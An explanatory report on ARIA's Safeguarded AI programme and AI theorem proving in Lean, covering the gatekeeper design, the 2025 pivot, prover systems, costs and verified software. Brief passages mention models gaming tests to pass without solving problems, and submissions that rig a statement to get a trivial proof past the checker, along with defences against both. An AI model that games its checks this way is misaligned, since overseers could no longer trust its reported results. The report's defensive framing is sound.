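# AI theorem proving, Lean and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

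## What the programme bets on and how a machine checks a proof

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body created by Act of Parliament to fund research at the edge of what is technically possible. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement, with a computer checking the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

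The drawback of formal verification is the labour it takes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, gives the example of the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which took about 27 person-years to verify for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA attributes much of that work to the search for proofs, and it bets that AI can take over the search.

The bet depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can take years and many dead ends, but a short program can check a finished one mechanically, because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The result does not depend on who or what found the proof. ARIA says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" because a bad proof will fail the check even if the AI system that produced it guessed, blundered or set out to deceive.

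### A proof in Lean

Most current AI provers write in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A proof assistant lets people write statements and proofs in a formal language and have a machine check them. Here is a theorem in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm; obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
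  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement that if two natural numbers m and n are both even (assumptions `hm` and `hn`), then m + n is even. `Even` comes from mathlib, the shared library of mathematics formalised in Lean, which defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r.

The other two lines are the proof, which is the part an AI would write. The second line uses the assumptions to name a number a with m = a + a and a number b with n = b + b. The third line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, then calls `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic, to confirm that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).

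Users don't have to trust `omega`, because commands of this kind, which Lean's users call tactics, only assemble a fully explicit proof. The kernel, the small core of the proof assistant, then checks that proof against the statement and accepts or rejects it. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty argument, the kernel would reject it. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, gives an example of a failed proof. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some k, so Lean immediately rejects an attempt to prove that 3 is odd using k = 2, which gives 5. Lean also has several independent kernels, and users can export a proof from one and check it with another, which guards against a mistake in any single kernel.

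Mathlib saves the prover from having to prove everything from scratch. De Moura says it contains more than 270,000 theorems in 2.2 million lines, written by over 750 contributors. It already includes the theorem above, so a prover that knew the library could replace both lines of proof with a single reference.

The kernel does not check whether a theorem states what was intended. Suppose someone had mistakenly added the assumption that m is smaller than itself. No number satisfies that assumption, so anything follows from it, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof even though the theorem would establish nothing about even numbers. A reader would spot this mistake at once in a one-line theorem, but it would be harder to spot in statements about power grids and supply chains, which the programme originally planned to use.

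### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", was the programme's first director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from the weakness of the usual safety tests for AI models. Evaluators ask a model a finite list of questions and estimate how often it answers unsafely, or they hire skilled users to provoke the worst answers they can (red-teaming). Both methods can reveal problems, but they give little confidence that none exist, because users will later try things that the testers did not. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour that holds across an infinite family of starting conditions, and no finite set of tests can establish that.

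His answer was the "gatekeeper", a design in which an AI system goes into operation only if a checked proof bounds its risk. The proof needs a world model, a specification and a proof certificate.

The world model is an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. Dalrymple requires one because harm happens in the world. A requirement stated only in terms of a neural network's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as resistance to slightly altered inputs, but not physical safety. AI assistants of roughly human ability would help experts draft the model, and people would review every change much as programmers review each other's code. That review is very important because the proof assumes the model is right about what can happen.

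A specification is the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Dalrymple's example limits the harm that an AI controller may cause. The probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. Evaluating this means running the world model twice under the same unknown circumstances, once with the AI in control and once with it idle, and looking for anyone who is harmed only in the first run. An AI that saved two people and injured a third would still have caused harm under this formula, because the rescues do not cancel the injury. Accidents that would have happened anyway do not count against the AI. The formula does not fix how long a run lasts, and 1 in 10,000 per day is a far laxer standard than 1 in 10,000 per decade. Somebody also has to define "harmed" in mathematical terms.

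The proof certificate is the evidence that the system meets the specification, and it is hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple took the idea from "certifying algorithms", programs that return each answer with enough extra information for a very simple checker to confirm it. He reasoned that the AI searching for certificates could be far beyond human ability, because its work would have to pass a checker that people had themselves formally verified.

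The division of labour is the same as in the Lean example, but here the difficulty lies in stating the theorem. The even-number theorem needed one definition, which mathlib supplied. A gatekeeper's theorem includes the whole world model in its statement, and no library comparable to mathlib exists for power grids or hospitals. A flawless proof about a poor model would be of little use. To partly address this, Dalrymple proposed monitors that would compare incoming data with the world model while the system ran and flag any sign that the model no longer matched reality.

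He split the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection he expected. Scaffolding (TA1) would build the modelling language, the tools and the checker, to answer the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Machine learning (TA2) would address the claim that training AI systems to satisfy such specifications could never be worthwhile. Applications (TA3) would show that organisations would use the result.

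Proof search belonged to the machine-learning strand. The team would fine-tune the most advanced available AI models to look for certificates that put an upper limit on the probability of a learned controller breaking its safety specification. The world models would supply the assumptions, and the TA1 checker would determine whether a certificate was accepted. This was much more specialised than proving theorems in Lean, because the proofs concerned physical systems controlled by neural networks and had to account for chance events and unknowns.

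In his revision of *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple said it was uncertain whether AI could find such proofs. He added a fallback that uses checkable records of randomised calculations, whose estimates approach the right answer as computing effort grows. These offer a weaker guarantee than a proven limit. By April 2025 the call for teams, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), listed proof certificates as one of the possible routes to safety verification. Safety verification was one of four objectives, alongside building world models, reasoning coherently about them and training the controllers.

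The programme's ambitions were much larger than its budget. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration in one narrow domain would help create a worldwide scientific consensus that advanced AI could be used only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Scientists would also agree that this approach would make superhuman AI safe to release within 15 years and, in the meantime, yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He argued that, in a simple game-theoretic model, these conditions would make it rational for rival AI developers to agree to the slower path.

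### Theorem proving in ARIA's own papers

The programme's interest in AI theorem proving goes back to *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which set out the research area before the programme began. Dalrymple noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the leading AI conferences mentioned terms related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods. But he found the recent work combining AI with these methods exciting, and said the newest language models had made much of it feasible only that year. His sources include ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics; Llemma, an open language model for mathematics; LeanDojo, which lets a language model retrieve relevant theorems while it writes Lean proofs; and papers on autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

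The reading list in the programme's current thesis, from May 2026, updates this with AlphaProof (Google DeepMind's olympiad-level prover) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The programme's designers were therefore following this field from the start, though a reading list shows little more than what they had in mind. Both documents list the theorem provers alongside papers on certificates for physical control systems, and success with theorem provers does not by itself establish anything about those certificates.

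### The pivot of November 2025

In April 2025 ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning strand, which it planned to fund through a single £18 million award to a non-profit body, new or existing. In a first phase, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would need unusually tight security and governance, because a general method for building AI that reliably meets its specification would also help people with harmful specifications. ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody. It also asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and to predict their own progress, allowing for general improvements in AI.

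Applications for the £18 million award closed on 1 October 2025, and by late November ARIA had cancelled it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple said he had come to think that he would more likely than not select no team. He thought a dedicated team was now much less valuable than when the programme started, because he expected AI companies to develop many of the same capabilities soon "by default", in the ordinary course of their work. He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they did not stop at once. Dalrymple agreed quickly, and so did the chief executive.

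Dalrymple said he had changed his mind because each of the last four or five leading models had beaten his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. The chart accompanying the interview uses data from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and shows the ability of leading models in software research and development, but it contains no theorem-proving scores. This is reasonable evidence for a general expectation, since writing a Lean proof is a kind of programming and a model that can complete longer software tasks will probably write longer proofs. It is weak evidence about the work ARIA had cancelled, which included finding limits on risk for physical systems with neural controllers, because software tasks do not directly measure that ability. Dalrymple himself spoke of "many" of the capabilities, so some might not arrive on their own.

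The £18 million went to the tools, a large change in the balance of the programme, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* had advertised only £14.2 million for the original tooling platform. Dalrymple reasoned that AI companies want hard new tasks to train their models on, and that an open-source toolkit would supply them. A model that learns to write code by passing tests can find ways to pass them without solving the problem. A kernel is much harder to cheat, because the proof must cover every case. If companies trained their models on the toolkit, the next models would be better at using it, and ARIA would not have to pay for the training.

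The applications also changed. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet, on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly depend. One reason he gave was that the programme has to have an effect sooner if AI is going to change society sooner, and information technology gives quicker feedback than physical infrastructure. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but let the existing projects finish.

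ARIA gives a further, more fundamental reason on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The applications were meant to demonstrate a way of releasing AI that carried far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense as long as developers might keep dangerous, dual-use models off the open market, a hypothesis ARIA now regards as false. Once anyone can use such models directly, a gatekeeper protects only the organisations that install one.

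### The thesis of May 2026

Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann, who had worked on it since before its launch, has taken over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the change of course. One is the pace of AI progress, for which she again links to METR's measurements and also to a general index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. The case therefore still rests on broad trends, although ARIA's cybersecurity call from the same month does cite scores on verification tasks.

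Her other reason is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Without one, the 2024 plan has no way to reduce the largest risks, because it relied on rival developers accepting a common restraint. Ammann's thesis aims instead for societal resilience, meaning software, hardware and infrastructure strong enough to withstand attacks by AI systems that no gatekeeper controls. This goal is more modest, but a single verified component can do some good without a treaty.

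ARIA has renumbered the technical areas, so older documents can be confusing. TA1 is now Tooling. TA2, which used to mean the machine-learning strand, since cancelled, now means Applications, and TA3 no longer exists. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for Tooling. The Applications money goes first to cybersecurity, through a £20 million call that has funded eight projects so far.

The tooling keeps much of the original design. Ammann still wants world models that combine chance, physical dynamics and neural networks, and specifications that compare an AI's actions with doing nothing. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, more than a dozen theory teams have been working on a common language for these models and specifications, and the work is meant to produce a dissertation-length definition. The emphasis on infrastructure is newer. Ammann argues that today's proof software suits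 human users. She wants a system that lets many AI agents work in parallel on proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, and that stores a theorem only after checking its proof.

As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, so part of the tooling budget goes to interfaces that help people write and audit these. She writes that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and lists this as an open question. This qualifies the slogan about speed without trust, because although the kernel will reject a false proof from an unreliable model, Ammann also wants AI to help write the world models and specifications, where a human reviewer has to catch the errors.

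## What AI proofs in mathematics show about ability and cost

ARIA's programme depends on AI that can find long proofs cheaply. Mathematics has the longest record of both ability and cost, starting with systems that needed days to solve a school competition problem.

### How AlphaProof works

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, treats a proof as a game for one player. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain, as Lean displays them partway through a proof. A move is a tactic, such as `omega` in the even-number example. The player loses one point per move and wins only when Lean accepts the whole proof, so the shortest accepted proof gets the best score. If a move splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts towards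 the score, which rewards dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current state of the proof as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program uses these estimates to decide what to try next. A goal estimated to need T more tactics has the value γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor, so a goal one tactic from completion is worth 1 and more distant goals are worth less. The program favours tactics with high values and adds a bonus for those that the network recommends but the program has rarely tried. When several goals must all be proved, it works on the one that seems hardest, because the attempt fails if any goal can't be proved.

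The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. It then needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary text into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement and Lean can still correctly check a proof or disproof of it. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from each success.

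This main phase of training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Translating the practice problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

For the hardest problems, Gemini also writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the target together until it can prove the target. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 189 held-out problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. AlphaProof proved 27.9% of them with two minutes on one chip per problem. With the extra training, it used 500 chip-days per problem, 360,000 times as much computing, and proved 56.1%.

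AlphaProof became famous for its result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Lean experts wrote the formal statements of the five non-geometry problems by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. It needed two to three days of extra training on each of the three, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole contest, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

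### Provers built on language models

AlphaProof chooses one tactic at a time. Most newer provers use a language model to plan the argument in something closer to ordinary mathematical prose.

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which it had trained on proofs made in two stages. A large general model sketched an argument and split the theorem into subgoals stated in Lean, then a smaller model proved the subgoals. The finished prover writes a whole proof in one pass. Hubert and colleagues list its score as 88.9% on miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, but only 5.3% on their held-out Putnam problems. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a search over Lean proof steps with a language model that drafts an argument, breaks it into lemmas (intermediate results) and translates those into Lean. With the help of a dedicated geometry solver, it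 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal performance, a year after AlphaProof's silver.

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a more recent design from a team based mainly at Princeton, plans the whole proof before trying to prove any of it. A language model writes a "blueprint", a set of definitions and lemmas that lead up to the theorem, with a record of which lemmas each proof may use. Copies of the model then try to prove the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a search tool for mathlib. If a copy can't prove a lemma, it reports either that the lemma is too hard, with a suggestion for how to split it, or that the lemma is false, with a Lean proof of its negation if possible. The system then revises the whole blueprint and tries again.

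On PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past Putnam problems stated in Lean, the first blueprint was enough to solve 200 problems, and 16 rounds of revision raised the total to 508. The same language model working without tools or a blueprint solved only 6.5% of a random sample of 200 problems, even with 32 tries at each.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Competition problems have known solutions that are short enough to write in an exam. In 2026, AI systems began to settle research questions that had been open for decades, and some of the proofs also had Lean versions.

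One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d for a shape with n faces in d dimensions, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. That left the weaker question of whether the diameter is always at most some polynomial in n and d, and specialists disagreed about the likely answer. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a 57-page disproof, produced by an internal model and checked in Lean. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, places it among major AI-driven results "in all areas of mathematics".

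Less than two weeks later, the same company released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without creases in either direction. The Lean theorem establishes that an exception exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the accepted proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and has no gaps. The six accompanying papers also assert, for example, that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the Lean theorem does not cover.

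The papers also contain a second, different proof, which builds on work by Kim Morrison, a former research mathematician who now works on Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) regrets that this proof has not yet been formalised in Lean, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The remark is a joke, but it reflects a change in what mathematicians expect from an AI proof. Morrison has posted a blueprint for the formalisation and invited readers to use their own AI systems to work on it.

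These two disproofs are the best known of many results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI warns in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Readers have to take more on trust with those results, a problem that Lean proofs are meant to avoid.

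The research results remove one serious reason to doubt ARIA's programme. In 2024 it was reasonable to suspect that AI provers could only recombine standard competition tricks, and that long, original arguments would stay out of reach.

### What a proof costs

Chung and colleagues give the clearest figures. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, on all 672 PutnamBench problems for $294 in model fees. That is $0.44 per problem attempted, or $0.58 for each of the 508 successful proofs. They also quote $0.21 per solved problem, but that figure excludes spending on failures, which was nearly two thirds of the total.

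In a second effort, the team gave the system proof sketches in ordinary language, written by other runs of DeepSeek models, and allowed up to four attempts. This raised the number solved to 597 and cost $985.67. The extra 89 proofs cost between $8 and $11 each, depending on whether the $985.67 includes the first run. The cost per proof rises quickly as the easier problems are used up.

The table compares these figures with those for two other systems, whose code is public but which run on commercial models. The numbers solved by AxProverBase and Hilbert are calculated from published percentages.

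| System | Language model | Solved, of 672 | Total cost | Per problem attempted | Per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 508 | $294 | $0.44 | $0.58 |
| Goedel-Architect with sketches | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with V4-Pro for some sketches | 597 | $986 | $1.47 | $1.65 |
| AxProverBase | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 368 | $8,467 | $12.60 | about $23 |
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 470 | over $163,000 | over $244 | over $345 |

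Chung and colleagues estimate Hilbert's cost at about $163,000 in one place and "close to $170,000" in another. They consider this too low because it covers a single run, while Hilbert's score came from up to 1,840 attempts per problem. The cost gap of more than 500-fold comes partly from cheaper models. Better planning also helps, since Hilbert's method solved 83.6% of miniF2F when the team ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 99.2% for Goedel-Architect on the same model.

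The sixty-cent price of a proof excludes the cost of training the language model and the labour of the people who had already written all 672 statements in Lean. Many Putnam solutions are published, so the model may have seen some of them in training. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place too late for the model to have trained on its solutions, the system solved three of six problems, each with a sketch from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

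Costs for research mathematics are much less certain. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October release used $100 to $1,000 of computing. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published results on 372. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost rises to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for an open problem. The most striking results probably cost far more. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time behind the Hirsch disproof.

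The success rate matters as well as the price. A mathematics project can pose 4,000 problems, publish the 9% that AI solves and lose little by shelving the rest, but someone verifying a particular system needs a proof of one particular theorem. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI chose famous open problems and most theorems about real systems should be much easier. Even so, the average cost of a success is a poor guide to whether AI will find the one proof an engineer needs.

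### Translating the statement

People supplied the formal statements for the problems behind the PutnamBench cost figures and AlphaProof's Olympiad result. Turning ordinary text into a formal statement, called autoformalisation, is a separate skill and is harder to score than proving.

Lean can confirm that a translated statement is well formed, but not that it means the right thing, so Hubert and colleagues used two stronger tests. In the first, they used AlphaProof to try to prove that the statement was equivalent to a correct version an expert had already written. This is automatic, but it works only where such a version exists, and a failure may just mean that AlphaProof could not find a proof. In the second, which they used for their main evaluation, about three Lean experts judged each translation.

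Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, their system's single best attempt was right for 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. The rate was 81.3% for Olympiad algebra but only 33.3% for combinatorics, where problems often describe a game or a procedure in words. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these error rates of 36% to 40% should not be taken as current. They show that a project can be strong at one of the two skills and weaker at the other, because the same project had already produced a prover of medal standard.

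People also make mistakes when they formalise mathematics. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F because some of its hand-written statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. They also found several faulty statements in PutnamBench. The experts had still not managed to formalise one of the 2024 Olympiad problems by the end of the first day.

A small error in translating a theorem into Lean can mean that the checked proof establishes the wrong statement. Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An AI disproof from 2026 shows that for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs. If the translator wrote "for some C" instead of "for every C", the statement would still look plausible and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it. But Erdős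 proved that weaker statement in 1946, and it doesn't disprove his conjecture.

Errors inside a proof are much less dangerous than errors in the top-level statement. One of Goedel-Architect's blueprints contained a lemma based on the assumption that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its list of binary digits. Mathlib lists the digits in reverse order, so the zero belongs at the beginning. The prover refuted the lemma with the number 5 as a counterexample, and the system corrected the blueprint. False lemmas came up in 292 of the 672 Putnam problems, but none of them could end up in a finished proof. The top-level statement isn't checked in this way, because nothing above it depends on its being right.

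### Matching a proof to an agreed statement

People who have agreed on a statement still need to know that a long AI-written file proves that statement and not a similar one. Suppose a submission began by redefining `Even` so that every number counted as even. A theorem about sums of even numbers would look the same, but Lean's kernel would accept a trivial proof of it.

SafeVerify and Comparator guard against this. SafeVerify checks a compiled Lean file containing the submitted proof against another containing the agreed statement. Its documentation on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, warns that it does not catch malicious code that runs during compilation, and advises users to compile submissions in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer.

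Comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs, includes a sandbox. A person first writes a short "challenge" file containing the statement, with a placeholder for the proof. Comparator builds the challenge and the submitted solution separately, then checks that every definition the statement relies on is the same in both. It also checks that the proof uses only approved axioms, and finally passes the solution to the kernel. The documentation on Reservoir lists what users still have to assume, chiefly that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct. Users can choose to run a second kernel too, in which case only one of the two has to be correct. The Lean manual calls Comparator the "gold standard", but recommends it only for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes.

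The disproof of Erdős's conjecture has a Comparator project. According to Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a reader has to audit only the challenge file, not the proof. That file defines the count of unit distances and states the theorem using only mathlib. Researchers who test provers apply similar rules. For example, *MechGeo* (2026), a study of Euclidean geometry in Lean, credits one of the provers only for proofs that leave the statement unchanged and use permitted axioms.

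These tools leave people only a page or so of definitions to read, but someone still has to read them. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release four days after it appeared, nobody had yet confirmed that its Lean statements matched the original problems. The audit site Go Check Yourself checked this first in its December audit, *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), looking for hidden extra assumptions in the Lean statement before building the proof.

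Mathematical statements in Lean are about as easy to check by reading as formal statements can be. One result in the October release is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from mathlib, so Leech and colleagues see "little room for rigging". Mathematicians have used the same definition for more than a century, and many of them could spot a mistake in those nine lines.

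Formal proof is harder in areas that mathlib covers poorly. In 2024 mathlib lacked basic school geometry concepts, such as incircles, and Hubert and colleagues found it impractical even to state many Olympiad geometry problems. They also note that AlphaProof worked with a fixed set of known concepts, while much research consists of inventing new ones.

A gatekeeper's world model has no library like mathlib to draw on, and it must also match a physical system. Mathlib's definition of a sphere is correct because mathematicians agree on it, and no measurement could show it to be wrong. None of the provers described here had to check whether a model of a physical system was missing something important, such as a fault that could cause a blackout in a power grid.

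## What AI-verified software shows

Software falls between pure mathematics and a power grid in how much people must formalise before they can prove anything about it. A program already has an exact text, so nobody has to model it from scratch, but somebody still has to write down what it should do. Before AI provers, proving that a program met its specification took so much work that few people tried.

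### The cost without AI

According to ARIA's cybersecurity call, seL4 took 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, which is roughly 340 lines per person-year. ARIA also cites CompCert, a C compiler proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. CompCert took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) give lower counts in *The HACMS program*. They put seL4 at two person-years of design and programming, 11 of proof and nine of research on the proof tools, and CompCert at three person-years in total. If AI could write proofs with little human work, it would mainly save the 11 years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that seL4 took so much work partly because its correct behaviour is hard to specify. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves like the original, but a microkernel has no specification that short. A compiler also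 works in separate passes, which engineers can verify one at a time, while the parts of a microkernel depend on each other.

Fisher and colleagues describe how DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether verified software could withstand skilled attackers. Its HACMS programme hired professional hackers, the Red Team, to attack several vehicles. At the start, the hackers had six weeks with the vehicles and their source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

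Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software had no memory errors and ignored any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The Red Team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

The next phase added an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. Both aircraft now ran seL4, which kept flight-critical software apart from an unverified camera application on Linux. The Red Team started with full administrator rights on the Linux side and still could not break out of it or disturb the flight. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application but nothing else.

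This is good evidence that verified components can resist remote attack, because the attackers knew the design and already had access to part of the system. However, HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and did not consider physical attacks. The engineers wrote much of the quadcopter's code in a language that prevents memory errors automatically, and reserved labour-intensive proofs like seL4's for a few critical parts.

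### The vericoding benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI models, given a formal specification, can write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The paper calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a loose description without a proof. One task is to add two numbers written as lists of binary digits. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to have the right value, but the model may use any method of addition that it can prove correct.

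The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed quality checks. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine off-the-shelf models five attempts at most tasks and returned the checker's error messages after each failure. The headline success rates, which ARIA quotes in its call, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, and the best single models did considerably worse.

| Language | Who completes the proof | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
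|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Model gives hints, automatic solver does the rest | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust) | Model gives hints, automatic solver does the rest | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | Model writes the proof, with help from tactics | 17.9% | 27% |

The Lean figures leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 41.8%.

Dafny and Verus leave most of the logical work to a solver, a program that searches automatically for a proof or a counterexample. The model mainly has to supply hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time the program goes round a loop. Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have seen fewer examples of it, and its proofs must rule out overflow, where a number grows too large for the space set aside to store it. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean came last mainly because models had learned it from mathematics,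 with little practice on code. Differences between the tasks can't fully explain the gap, because on one set of 172 tasks that exists in all three languages, the combined scores were 96% for Dafny, 78% for Verus and 44% for Lean.

Lean's low scores are now out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. In the original set-up, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5% in 2025. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search mathlib. It solved 60.3% with up to ten model calls per task and 95.0% with up to 50. The ten-call run cost about $65 in total, or 26 cents per solved task, on the generous assumption that rereading the earlier conversation is free.

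The 95% applies to only part of the Lean benchmark. Yao left out several groups of tasks, mostly because AI had written their specifications from documentation or Python code. One group has 603 tasks based on NumPy, a numerical library, and the nine original models together solved only 7.6% of them.

The programs are also short. Bursuc and colleagues say a typical solution has fewer than 100 lines, while seL4 is nearly 100 times as long and its parts depend on each other. Yao considers the benchmark almost exhausted and calls for harder ones based on modern code. Researchers have begun to build them. *AxDafny* (2026) includes competition programming problems, and *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build whole verified repositories.

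### Proofs about working code

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a project at the company Runtime Verification that worked on eight pieces of cryptographic code, most of them from Plonky3, an open-source toolkit for proving that a computation ran correctly. A translator first turns the Rust code into Lean, and engineers write a specification for it. The engineers and two AI provers, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, then write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them.

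Klaus and colleagues' main example is a function of about 15 lines that decides how much a protocol should shrink a problem in each round. The team stated six theorems about it, and Aleph proved two in February 2026. The first shows that the function never shrinks the problem by more than a set maximum. The second shows that it doesn't shrink the problem past its final target size when no further input is due. The other four were still unproved when the team wrote its report in May.

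The AI provers did well on simple arithmetic and routine reasoning about branches in the code. People still had to write the specifications, find the loop invariants and prove some of the algebra. For one target, the translator could not handle the production code, so the engineers rewrote that code's mathematical core by hand. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the rewritten one.

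Klaus and colleagues conclude that AI made them more productive but did not change the basic structure of the work. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin, consisting of two AI-proved theorems and some informal trials, and they don't report the hours spent. Provers have also improved since February.

A more impressive example comes from a 2026 talk on Lean by de Moura's co-founder at the non-profit that develops it. A general-purpose AI, working on its own, converted the widely used compression library zlib from C to Lean. The Lean version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original, provided the data fits within the output limit.

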